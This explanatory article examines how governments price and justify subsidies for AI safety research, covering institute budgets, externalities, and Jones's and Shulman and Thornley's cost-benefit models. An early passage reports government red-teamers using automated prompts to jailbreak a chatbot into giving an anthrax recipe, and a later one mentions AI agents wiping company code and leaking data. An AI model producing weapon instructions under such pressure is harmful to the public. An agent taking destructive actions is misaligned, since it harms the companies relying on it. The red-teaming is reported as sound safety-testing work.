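# How governments should price and justify public subsidies for AI safety research

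## Public money for AI safety research and the economics needed to judge it

AI safety research is work meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems behave as intended, test them for dangerous abilities, or limit the harm they can do. AI companies, philanthropists and governments each fund some of it. Governments use grants, public institutes, tax relief and free computing, all of which are subsidies, meaning public support that lowers the cost of an activity to those who do it. Free testing of a company's model by a public institute counts as a subsidy because the company would otherwise have to pay for the test or go without. Pricing a subsidy means deciding how large it should be, and justifying it means showing that the public gains more from the money than it would have by keeping it or spending it on something else.

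The UK AI Security Institute's work includes testing the safeguards on chatbots. The institute is a research body inside Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and the government set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, in The Indian Express, describes four of its experts trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax. Direct requests failed, so the experts used an algorithm to send thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team got past the safeguards on a new version of ChatGPT in about six hours. The team reports such findings to the companies, which try to fix the faults.

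Other projects try to build AI differently from the start. LawZero is a Montréal non-profit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in June 2025. Its main project, "Scientist AI", is a system that would give evidence-based answers without pursuing goals of its own, according to LawZero (2026). BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* explains that one intended use is to monitor AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves.

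Governments also give a good deal of public money to outside researchers in small amounts. The AI Security Institute reports more than £15 million in grant funding, and it gives away Inspect, a software tool for testing models. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million fund for researchers working on problems such as AI misuse and the failure of critical systems. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) reports that four Canadian projects have joined the Alignment Project, a British-led grant programme, and will receive up to C$165,000 a year.

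### What public bodies spend

In June 2025 the British government's Spending Review, which sets departmental budgets for several years, gave the institute £240 million, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. The plans that DSIT (2025) published that October spread this money over four years from 2026/27, at £60 million a year. People often quote the £240 million alongside a budget of £66 million a year, but the plans allot £66 million only for 2025/26. The original plan was therefore a cut of about 9% in cash terms, although DSIT described the money as enough to maintain current operations.

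That plan has since changed. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute in October 2026, without specifying the period it covers. If the government spreads the money evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, the annual budget will rise from £60 million to £100 million.

The American counterpart, part of the Commerce Department, is far smaller. It began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence and has no permanent leader, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

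Sources put CAISI's budget at either $10 million or $15 million a year, depending on whether they count a loan. Congress first appropriated $10 million in the spending bill for fiscal 2024, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Colleagues Lead Effort to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, and the same amount for fiscal 2025 and 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP arrives at $15 million by adding half of a $10 million loan that the centre received across fiscal 2025 and 2026 from the Technology Modernization Fund, a separate federal fund. The $10 million figure is the better measure of the centre's regular income. The White House asked for $27 million for fiscal 2027, about a third of what IFP thinks the centre needs.

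The same ambiguity probably explains why two comparisons with Britain differ. In July 2026 Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put the UK institute's funding at almost six times that of the US centre, while the Associated Press in November put it at about eight times. At roughly $1.33 to the pound, £66 million is nearly six times $15 million, and £60 million is about eight times $10 million.

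Canada first funded a small national AI safety institute, then promised a larger sum to a single organisation, LawZero. The institute's initial budget was C$50 million over five years (Government of Canada, *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, 2024). Of the federal money, C$27 million goes to CIFAR, a research organisation that runs the institute's grant programme, which awarded C$2.4 million in 2025 (Davidson, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*, 2026). A national AI strategy in June 2026 pledged C$50 million for the institute (BetaKit, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*), but it is unclear whether this is new money or the 2024 sum again. In September, Canada and Germany promised LawZero up to C$300 million, with C$150 million coming from Canada and €100 million from Germany (Gowling WLG, *Investing In Intelligence*,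 2026). Canada's share is three times the institute's original five-year budget.

The available figures for the European Union concern enforcement more than research. The EU AI Office, which oversees the most capable models under the AI Act, opened a €9 million tender in July 2025 for help monitoring their risks (Werner 2025, *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*). The office has more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The sums below leave out the institutes in Japan, Singapore, India and China.

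Budgets of named institutes omit the safety work that ordinary science agencies fund. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* reports that the US National Science Foundation was spending nearly $800 million a year on AI research, of which only about $20 million went to programmes devoted to trustworthy AI. The analysts also took a random sample of 500 grants from 2018 to 2022 and sorted the AI projects among them by hand. They classed 10% to 15% of the AI money as trustworthy AI, a category that includes fairness and privacy. Robustness and safety, which is closer to what safety research means here, received about 6%. If that share held across the foundation's whole AI budget, it would come to some $48 million a year, several times what the US centre receives. This estimate is rough, because the sample covered only the computer science directorate and the sorting involved a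 lot of judgment. Still, it suggests that comparing countries by their institutes alone understates US spending.

### Safety spending beside AI spending

There is no agreed estimate of world spending on AI safety research for 2025 or 2026. The main gap is in data on developers' spending. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have safety teams, and their cost may well exceed all the public money above. There is also no agreed total for philanthropy.

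Some projects also combine public and private support. Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, which will use AI to detect biological threats, gets £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to HM Treasury. The credits give the lab free use of the companies' models, and providing them probably costs the companies less than their stated value.

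The British, American and Canadian institutes together have had roughly $110 million a year. US private investment in AI was about a thousand times as much in 2024, at $109.1 billion, according to *Securing America's AI Future* (2025), a submission from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Even if LawZero received its entire C$300 million in a single year, public spending on this count would stay below half of one per cent of that investment. The comparison is crude, since it sets three governments against one country's private sector and omits the developers' own safety work. It also cannot show that governments spend too little. A field can be small because nobody will pay for valuable work or because there is little valuable work to buy, and economics is needed to distinguish the two.

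### A method that costs 10

Suppose an AI developer could create a method that stops its models from giving out instructions for making weapons. Creating the method would cost the developer 10, in any unit of money. It would save the developer 6 by reducing lawsuits and the loss of customers. It would save everyone else 20, partly by preventing harm and partly by sparing other developers from repeating the research.

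The developer would receive a benefit of 6 from work that costs 10, a loss of 4, so it does not pursue the method. Society as a whole would receive a benefit of 26 for the same cost, a net gain of 16. A subsidy of more than 4 would make the work profitable for the developer, which would then do it.

Economists call the 20 an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price. The damage an unsafe model does to strangers is also an externality. The 20 is also a spillover, because it is a benefit of research that goes to people who did not pay for it.

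A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and from which nobody can easily be excluded. Inspect comes close, since anyone can download it and one user's copy doesn't interfere with another's. Not all safety research is a public good, though. The UK institute shares much of its work only with certain agencies and companies, and a developer that kept its new method secret could charge rivals for it, which would move some of the 20 into its own 6. Publishing the method makes the knowledge a public good. But if the method prevents an anthrax attack, the people it saves benefit even if it is never published, and no one can charge them for that protection.

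CNAS uses this reasoning to argue that some research will stay underfunded if commercial incentives alone guide it. Its proposals for federal funding include work that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or publish, and shared standards and benchmarks, which have an uncertain payoff for any one firm.

Let *c* be the cost of a project, *b* the benefit to the developer and *e* the benefit to everyone else. The developer will do the project without a subsidy if *b* > *c*. The project is worth doing for society if *b* + *e* > *c*. A subsidy can help only when *c* lies between *b* and *b* + *e*, and the smallest one that works is just over *c* − *b*.

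### Whether, how much and for how long

People who argue about safety subsidies often run three questions together, and the example helps to pull them apart.

In this example, the method is worth more than it costs, but the developer will not pay for it. Small changes to the numbers would remove the case for a subsidy. If the method saved the developer 12, the developer would go ahead without a subsidy. If it saved everyone else only 3, the total benefit would be 9 against a cost of 10, and the subsidy would fund work that costs more than it is worth. Even with the original numbers, the government could instead require the method by law, in which case the developer rather than the taxpayer would bear the loss of 4.

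The value of a subsidy also depends on whose benefits a government counts. The benefit of 20 is spread over the whole world. If only 3 of it reaches British residents, Britain would lose by paying more than 4 on its own, but Britain and several partners would gain by splitting the bill. This is one reason for governments to pool money, as Canada and Germany did for LawZero.

Any payment between 4 and 20 leaves both the developer and everyone else better off than they would be without the method. But a payment of 15 buys nothing more than a payment of 5, so the extra 10 is a gift from taxpayers to the developer. A greater danger therefore doesn't by itself justify a larger subsidy. If the method saved everyone else 20,000 instead of 20, a subsidy of just over 4 would still be enough.

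The size of the danger matters more once there are several possible projects. Suppose three developers each have a different method, with the same benefits but different costs:

| Developer | Cost | Saving to itself | Saving to everyone else | Subsidy must exceed | Net gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 20 | 4 | 16 |
| B | 18 | 6 | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| C | 31 | 6 | 20 | 25 | −5 |

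A government that knew all the costs would pay A a little over 4 and B a little over 12, and would turn C away. Governments rarely know the costs. If a government has to offer everyone the same sum, an offer of 5 gets only A's method, and an offer of 13 gets A's and B's for 26. The standard textbook answer, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, is to offer the full external benefit of 20. That funds every project worth doing and no others, but here it costs 40 for work that a better-informed government could have bought for about 16. If the benefit to others rises from 20 to 30, C's method becomes worth funding too. A larger danger therefore justifies a larger total budget mainly because more expensive projects become worthwhile, and it is no reason to pay more for the cheap ones.

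DSIT estimates that each pound of public research spending yields £8 of net benefits in the long run. This average for public research in general is not enough to determine how much to spend on AI safety, because the next pound spent there could return much more or much less.

How long a subsidy should last depends on how long the gap of 4 lasts. If courts or customers begin to punish unsafe models more heavily, the developer's own saving might rise from 6 to 11, and the subsidy would then pay for something the developer would do anyway. The right length also depends on the type of work, since a testing tool needs to be built only once and then maintained, whereas every new model needs testing again. IFP expects that the US centre's tests, once built, could run for many years before needing major updates, so the centre could concentrate its engineering at the start. That seems optimistic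 for a technology that changes this fast. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who sponsored a bill on the centre, said at the July hearing covered by FedScoop that the need for the centre's work grows as models progress.

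## The case for paying in proportion to the risk

Governments have a standard way of deciding how much to spend on saving lives. A transport department considering whether to require a new safety device estimates how many deaths it would prevent, puts a money value on them and compares the total with the cost. One view is that the same method should set the budget for AI safety research. On this view, if AI might kill a great many people, research that makes this less likely saves lives on average, and a government should keep funding more of it as long as each life saved costs less than the value it uses elsewhere.

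People who use the method reach very different figures. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, arrives at hundreds of billions of dollars a year for the United States. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley, who write on catastrophic risk, estimate that the AI measures they want would cost no more than $10 billion over ten years. Even that rate is about a hundred times what Congress gives the US AI centre.

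### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying from some hazard this year, so on average one of them will die. If each would pay $1,000 to eliminate the hazard, together they would pay $10 million to save that one life. Economists call this $10 million the value of a statistical life. It reflects what people would pay for many small reductions in risk, not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

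Some economists estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, while others infer it from how much more employers have to pay for dangerous work or what households spend on smoke alarms and bicycle helmets. American agencies rely mainly on wages and European ones on surveys, according to Shulman and Thornley's *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, within a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

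Jones rounds this to $10 million. Avoiding a 1% chance of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next two decades, that comes to roughly 5% of income every year.

The $10 million figure is hard to apply to large risks because the studies behind it mostly concern risks of around 1 in 10,000. A household that would pay $1,000 to avoid a risk that small could not pay $100,000 to avoid one a hundred times as large without going short of nearly everything else. The $100,000 is also the value of removing the whole risk, while a budget would remove only part of it. Jones built a model to deal with both problems.

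### Jones's model

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses the response to Covid-19 as a benchmark. The disease had a mortality rate of about 0.3%, and the United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back their activity to avoid it. Jones reasons that if AI is at least as dangerous, a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile, though he grants that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount for Covid.

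In the model, one person represents the whole population. This person has an income over about ten years and splits it between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. A single moment of danger comes at the end of the period, when either everyone dies or life goes on. Each dollar spent on safety leaves a dollar less to enjoy now but slightly improves the chance of enjoying the rest of life. Spending should rise until the last dollar reduces enjoyment now by as much as it increases the expected enjoyment of the rest of life. Each further dollar given up also hurts more than the one before, which is how the model accounts for the household that cannot spare $100,000.

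Some rearranging turns this balance into a short formula:

*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *v*

Here *s* is the share of income spent on safety, so the left side is safety spending relative to consumption. On the right, *η* is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%, *δ* is the risk itself, and *v* is the value of a person's remaining life as a multiple of consumption.

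Jones makes a rough estimate using numbers he regards as low. He assumes that the risk is 1% and that spending 1% more reduces it by 0.01% of its current level, which makes *η* 0.01. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 that the average American consumed in 2023. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8%, so it could make sense to spend 1.8% of GDP on safety.

The full model replaces the fixed 0.01 with an assumption about how spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the risk is 1% and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, a second year's GDP would remove half of what was left of it, and so on. With these numbers, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

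Jones then changes one assumption at a time. The best share drops to 5.9% of GDP if spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk, and to 8.3% if a life is worth $5 million. The baseline gives future people no weight, and counting the welfare of one future generation as large as the present one raises the share to 29.5%.

Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations, randomly drawing inputs such as the risk (0 to 2%) and the share of it that could be removed (0 to 100%). The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The average depends heavily on the ranges, which Jones chose rather than estimated from data on what safety spending has achieved.

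The best budget is zero when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of survival. As a quick test, Jones multiplies the value of the removable risk, measured in years of income, by the effectiveness of spending. A product below 1 means the best budget is zero. At the baseline the product is 3. It would fall to 0.6 if spending were one-fifth as effective, or to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, and either change would make the best budget zero.

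### A mismatch in the units

The baseline policy cannot be the best one available, because it costs about four times what it delivers. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000. This lowers the risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. Even that figure is slightly too high, because Jones's own calculation reduces the $10 million to allow for people being ten years older when the danger arrives.

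The cause appears to be that the model measures spending in ten-year units but the value of life in one-year units. A footnote in the March 2025 draft treats one year's GDP as a tenth of a period's income, so each period is ten years. But the figure of 180 for the value of life is a multiple of one year's consumption, and should be 18 in ten-year units. The mismatch makes life look ten times as valuable, relative to spending, as Jones's inputs imply.

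Reading the 15.8% as a single payment doesn't make the costs and benefits balance either. The economist Danial Lashkari seems to read it this way in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, which gives the baseline as 0.16 times $86,000, or nearly $14,000 a person. That would be a bargain if it still lowered the risk by the whole 0.33 points. But by Jones's definition of effectiveness, 16% of one year's GDP would lower the risk by only about 0.05 points, worth some $5,000.

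Jones's August 2025 slides use the same calibration, in which spending a year's GDP reduces the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That means spending $85,000 for a reduction worth $25,000. The abstract of the published chapter still states that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justifiable in most cases. In a January 2026 interview for Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026), Jones repeated that the United States should spend at least 1%, or more than $310 billion, a year. Neither Lashkari nor Judith Chevalier mentions the mismatch between cost and benefit in their formal comments on the work.

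With that corrected, Jones's quick test gives 0.3 at the baseline instead of 3, so the best budget there is zero. In a rough recalculation of the simulations, the best budget is zero in more than four-fifths of them, up from a third.

Large spending can still be worthwhile. In the model, the best share to spend depends on the risk multiplied by the value of life. Dividing the value of life by ten therefore has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, so at the lower value Jones's results still hold for risks ten times as large as those he assumed.

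| Best share of GDP, each year for ten years | Risk in Jones's draft | Risk needed once the units match |
|---|---|---|
| 8.3% | 0.5% | 5% |
| 15.8% | 1% | 10% |
| 23.2% | 2% | 20% |

Jones cites a survey of AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. The corrected model can still justify spending 8.3% of GDP if the risk is 5%, but it can't justify any spending if the risk is 1%, which Jones presented as the cautious case.

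The rough calculation holds up better. With 18 in place of 180, it gives 0.18% of GDP, or about $56 billion a year, still far more than the United States spends. This is because it assumes that 1% more spending cuts the risk by the same percentage no matter how little the country already spends, which makes the first dollars extremely productive. If the country were spending $100 million over a decade, an extra $1 million would save 340 American lives on average, worth $3.4 billion. In the full model at its baseline, the first dollar returns only 30 to 40 cents. The size of the budget depends almost entirely on which assumption is closer to the truth, and Jones has no evidence to show which one is.

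Jones has acknowledged part of this. In *A.I. & Economic Growth* (Jones 2025), a talk to public affairs executives that October, he described the simple calculation as incomplete because it ignores how effective the spending is. He still thought $100 billion, a third of 1% of GDP, was easy to justify, and he asked whether a tax on AI chips might pay for it. If the $100 billion is spent every year for ten years, it costs about $2,900 per American in total and pays for itself if it lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points, say from 1% to 0.97%. At Jones's baseline effectiveness, though, it would lower the risk by only about 0.012 points.

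### Shulman and Thornley's calculation

Shulman and Thornley estimate the cost of a particular list of measures and check whether the benefits are larger. They don't try to find the best possible budget, so their argument depends much less on the shape of a curve that nobody has observed.

The analysis covers any event that kills at least five billion people, and considers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI together. Most of its risk estimates come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chances over the next hundred years at 10% for an AI catastrophe, 3% for an engineered pandemic and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the combined risk is spread evenly over time, each American has about a 1% chance of dying in such an event in the next decade, which is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

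The measures include better protective equipment, prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new germs, arms control, and research on AI safety and governance. Shulman and Thornley expect the whole list to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to lower the chance of a catastrophe in that decade by at least 0.1 percentage points.

- A catastrophe that killed five of the world's nine billion people would kill each American with a probability of five in nine. Lowering its chance by 0.1 points therefore lowers each American's chance of death by about 0.055 points.
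- Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average.
- At $7 million a life, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
- Discounting for a ten-year delay reduces this to $646 billion.

Discounting means giving less weight to costs and benefits the further off they are, partly because people prefer to have things sooner and partly because money could earn a return in the meantime. At 7% a year, $100 of benefit in ten years counts as about $51 today, and at 3% as about $74. American guidance has told agencies to try both rates. Shulman and Thornley use 7% and assume that the government pays the entire cost at the start while the whole benefit arrives at the end. Both choices shrink the benefit relative to the cost, which makes their conclusion harder to reach.

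The benefit of $646 billion still exceeds the cost of $400 billion. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans alive today, so it would exceed the cost even if people not yet born counted for nothing. Valuing each year of healthy life at $100,000 instead lowers the benefit to about $412 billion, just above the cost. The paper's best guess is that the measures would reduce the risk by 0.5 percentage points. With that reduction, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is about $8 trillion, or more than 20 times the cost.

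Their argument for the 0.1 points is thin. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds, covering all the ways our own might turn out, and claim that the measures would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar and find it plausible, but it is a judgment, and they admit that a full defence would take more room than a chapter allows.

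### The break-even for AI alone

Showing that the whole list is worth buying doesn't show that each item is. The authors' itemised estimate totals about $320 billion, of which some $300 billion would go on pandemics and at most $10 billion on AI safety and governance, so the list would still be worth buying even if the AI money achieved nothing.

The pandemic measures also have a record of past disasters to support them, which the AI measures lack. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. A government can therefore justify the measures by the harm ordinary pandemics do, without guessing about a catastrophe that has never happened.

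The same numbers can still be used to test the AI part through break-even analysis, which takes the cost as given and calculates how large the benefit must be to cover it. If reducing the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, then $10 billion of spending breaks even if it reduces the risk by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000. With the authors' preferred values for life and the discount rate, the threshold drops to about 1 in 160,000.

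Ord's estimate of a 10% risk over a century is equivalent to roughly 1% over a decade. To break even, the AI programme would have to remove about 1/700 of that risk. It could still plausibly break even if Ord's estimate were much too high, but if the estimate were a hundred times too high, the programme would have to remove about 15% of the risk, which would be much harder to do with $10 billion.

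Countries that pooled their money could justify the same spending with a smaller reduction in risk than one country would need. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious figures, a coalition could justify paying $1 trillion to cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, but the United States alone could not.

### Why they leave future generations out

Many people who worry about AI give a different reason for spending on AI safety research. If humanity died out, future generations would never live, and they could include an enormous number of people. On this view, almost any reduction in the risk of extinction is worth almost any price. Philosophers call the view longtermism when it makes the far future a leading concern.

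Shulman and Thornley think governments can't use this argument, although they have some sympathy with its aims. It depends on the belief, which many voters don't hold, that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. A government that acted on it would also have to make extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk. It might pay scientists large salaries to stay away from slightly dangerous technologies, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. To fund this, it would raise taxes on consumption and cut programmes such as Social Security. A democratic government that did so would lose the support of most of its citizens.

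Ordinary cost-benefit analysis has neither problem. Agencies already use it, and under it people pay only for safety that is worth the money to them. Shulman and Thornley also claim that a government that funded every measure passing this test would reduce existential risk by almost as much as one acting on the longtermist argument. They advise longtermists to campaign for the ordinary test. For measures that mainly help the distant future, such as refuges, they say longtermists should try to persuade voters, and governments should pay when voters are willing.

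Advocates would therefore be inconsistent if they valued a safety programme by counting trillions of future people and then compared the result with the price per life that a transport department uses. Shulman and Thornley object to this practice. If governments accepted such calculations, they would fund far more than their citizens would tolerate. Jones's result of 29.5% of GDP is a mild case because it counts only one future generation, but it shows how quickly the total grows once future people are counted.

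### A case that needs no catastrophe

Some officials will not accept any estimate of the chance that AI kills billions of people. For them, the programme has to pay for itself through smaller benefits, and break-even analysis can also test whether it would. RAND, an American research organisation, has used this method to assess whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified. According to the summary in Society Speaks' *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid, veiligheid* (2026), the study covers a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

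Shulman and Thornley expect their AI measures to cost at most $10 billion, which is about 0.03% of one year's US GDP. At $10 million a life, that sum equals the value of 1,000 lives. For comparison, about 41,000 Americans die on the roads every year. If AI accidents cost the country $20 billion a year, a figure chosen only for illustration, a $10 billion research programme that prevented 5% of the damage would cover its cost in ten years, before discounting.

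Jackson (2026), another RAND author, describes where losses of this kind might come from in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*. He lists incidents in which AI agents wiped a company's code, leaked sensitive information or disrupted commercial services, and he expects such accidents to become a normal part of life as companies connect AI to already complicated systems. A single incident might cost from millions to billions of dollars. Each would fall well short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could offset much of what the country gains from AI.

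This makes the benefits more credible, since the accidents are already happening and people can count them. It also weakens the case for public money. A company that loses its code to a faulty agent bears the loss itself and will look for a safer product, so the developer has a reason to do the research without a subsidy. The developer has much less reason to fund research that would prevent deaths among strangers. Jackson also thinks resilience depends more on how people deploy models than on how developers build them, and some of the savings he has in mind would come from better management and emergency preparation.

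### How far a low threshold goes

Critics can fairly object that the main inputs to all these calculations are guesses. No AI catastrophe has occurred, and nobody has measured how much a dollar of research lowers the chance of one. Lashkari questions Jones's figure of 0.01 and lists several reasons to distrust surveys of experts. A separate literature covers doubts about the risk itself.

This objection is close to fatal for Jones's model. The model requires an estimate of how the benefit changes with every extra dollar, and its answer ranges from nothing to a fifth of GDP as the inputs vary within ranges that reasonable people hold. Break-even analysis requires much less information. A government deciding on a $10 billion programme needs only some confidence that it would lower the risk by more than 0.0015 points, even if it can't tell whether the reduction would be 0.01 points or 0.1.

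*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion to Jones's original model: even an unlikely catastrophe justifies very large spending on AI safety. In some cases, the person in the model would prefer that nobody developed the technology at all. This supports taking small probabilities seriously, but it is weaker support for any particular research budget, because not developing the technology is a different policy from studying how to make it safe.

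Jones's work has the same gap. His "mitigation" covers anything that lowers the risk, and in his August 2025 slides he mentions safety research, slowing AI down and concentrating on narrow systems for medicine. The economist Joshua Gans, who heard the paper at a conference, argues in *I think we will be ok* that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence is to slow the improvement of AI dramatically. He doesn't expect that to happen, because AI is worth too much. Lashkari also doubts that mitigation can be separated from the pace of development. If they are right, most of the cost of mitigation would be income lost by going slower, and a government could accept Jones's 1% of GDP while giving research only a small part of it. Break-even analysis avoids this problem when the programme being tested consists only of research.

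It is also unclear whether $10 million is the right price for this kind of death. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts that society should invest significantly against the danger, but points out that governments set that figure for car and aeroplane safety, not for human extinction. She roughly estimates that about $3 billion of US spending on asteroid defence lowered the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by 12 in a million. That implies a value of about $0.75 million a life, a tenth of the $7.5 million she takes as Jones's benchmark.

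Her figure shows what politicians have been willing to pay, which may differ from what they ought to pay. In a 2023 survey that she cites, 60% of Americans thought asteroid defence should be NASA's highest priority. She suggests that the public may find it hard to judge small probabilities, and that countries may hold back in the hope that others will pay. If her figure of $0.75 million a life were used anyway, the $10 billion AI programme would break even at a risk reduction of about 1 in 7,000 instead of 1 in 65,000. Someone who thinks the programme would remove a hundredth of a 1% risk, or 1 in 10,000, would need to be only a little more optimistic to support it.

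The drawback of a low threshold is that nearly everything passes it. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the $10 million that Congress gives the US AI centre each year has to lower the risk by only 1 in 65 million to pass. No evidence could distinguish an effect that small from zero, or from a small increase in the risk, so the test relies on the belief that the research helps at all. One reader questions that belief in a comment on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about Jones's paper ("OOMs" are orders of magnitude, or factors of ten). The commenter notes that people in the field often accuse one another of making AI more dangerous, and says that a sudden $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. This worry applies much less to a few million dollars for testing models than to a vast new programme that has to find enough projects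 to fund.

Passing the test also doesn't make a programme the best use of the money. Another commenter under the same post notes that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of the $10 million per life in Jones's calculation. A government that valued foreign lives equally would fund those charities first. Most governments give their own citizens much more weight, so a better comparison for these governments is road safety or clean air at home, where they already accept paying millions of dollars per life saved.

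Even if one $10 billion programme reduces the risk enough to justify its cost, a second one of the same size may not. The first $10 billion would presumably go to the most promising projects and the most capable researchers, and the next $10 billion to whatever was left. A government has to consider whether each additional $10 billion would lower the risk by another 1 in 65,000. The case for paying in proportion to the risk is therefore much stronger for a programme of the size Shulman and Thornley propose than for Jones's hundreds of billions a year.

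## The case for making AI developers pay

Even if a $10 billion research programme is worth its cost, governments still have to decide who should pay for it. One view is that AI developers should, because they create the risk and earn the profits. If the public paid instead, taxpayers who never use a chatbot would face the danger and also fund the research. This view applies the polluter-pays principle from environmental policy, under which whoever causes a harm should pay to prevent it or clean it up.

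The case for making AI developers pay rests partly on fairness and partly on incentives. Charging developers may be fair, but it makes them more careful only if safer developers pay less.

### How a corrective tax works

A corrective tax charges a firm for the harm it does to others, so that the firm treats this harm as one of its own costs. The safety method in the earlier example costs its developer 10, saves the developer 6 and saves everyone else 20. Suppose 14 of that 20 is harm the developer's own model would otherwise do to strangers, and 6 is research that rival developers no longer have to repeat. The government charges the developer 14 if it releases the model without the method and nothing if it uses the method. The method is now worth 6 + 14 = 20 to the developer, so the developer pays the 10 itself. A subsidy of just over 4 would have produced the same method, but at taxpayers'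 expense.

A subsidy also does not raise the cost of the risky activity. Suppose a second model would bring its developer a profit of 5 and do 9 of harm that no known method can prevent, and that it is worth no more to customers than the price they pay. Releasing it would make society worse off by 4. The developer would still gain 5 by releasing it, however much the government spent on safety research. A charge of 9 would turn that gain into a loss of 4, so the developer would not release the model.

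A government has to estimate the harm to set the charge, and estimates for catastrophic risks vary enormously. Suppose training a model carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 330 million Americans. That is 33,000 deaths on average, and at $10 million a life the correct tax is $330 billion. No developer could pay this, so the tax would amount to a ban. If the chance is 1 in a million, the tax is $3.3 billion, which the largest companies might be able to pay. Nobody can currently tell which probability is closer to the truth.

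### Levies on revenue, computing and chips

An earmarked levy is a charge on an industry, and the law reserves the money raised for a stated purpose. It is easier to set than a corrective tax because the rate depends on the cost of the research, not the size of the danger.

If the companies that have to pay sell $100 billion of AI services a year in total, a 1% levy would raise $1 billion a year. That is about nine times what the British, American and Canadian institutes together have had each year, and over ten years it would cover the whole of Shulman and Thornley's AI programme. If the law covered only $50 billion of sales, the rate would have to be 2% to raise the same amount. Even if companies passed on the full 1%, a $20 monthly subscription would rise by 20 cents, so they would probably lose few customers.

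Revenue is a convenient base for a levy because companies already record it. A levy on computing would track the danger more closely if it covered only the largest training runs. A levy on chips, which Jones has raised as a possibility, would need to involve only a few sellers, but a weather service would pay as much per chip as a developer of frontier models. With any of these bases, a careful developer pays as much as a careless one of the same size. A small levy can therefore fund safety research, but by itself it does little to make developers safer.

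Politicians and investors proposed several much larger charges on AI companies in 2026. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes two Senate plans and a bill from three members of the House of Representatives. The House bill would tax either the value of tokens (the small units of data that models process) or revenue from AI services, whichever raises more. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) describes Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal that companies hand over shares. The hedge fund Bridgewater also has a plan for a token tax, according to HedgeCo's *Bridgewater Pitched Policymakers on an AI “Token Tax”* (2026).

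| Proposal | Charge | Use of the revenue |
|---|---|---|
| House bill (Casar, Jacobs and Foushee) | 2% of token value or 3% of AI revenue, rising with unemployment | Jobs in housing construction, infrastructure, child care and elder care |
| Sanders | One-time 50% tax, paid in shares, on AI companies with sales above $200 million a year | Dividends for the public, education, health care and housing |
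| Bridgewater | 35% of AI usage | AI company shares for citizens; possibly lower taxes on workers and help for displaced workers |
| Senator Ron Wyden | New excise tax and changes to the tax treatment of data centres | Partly help for displaced workers |
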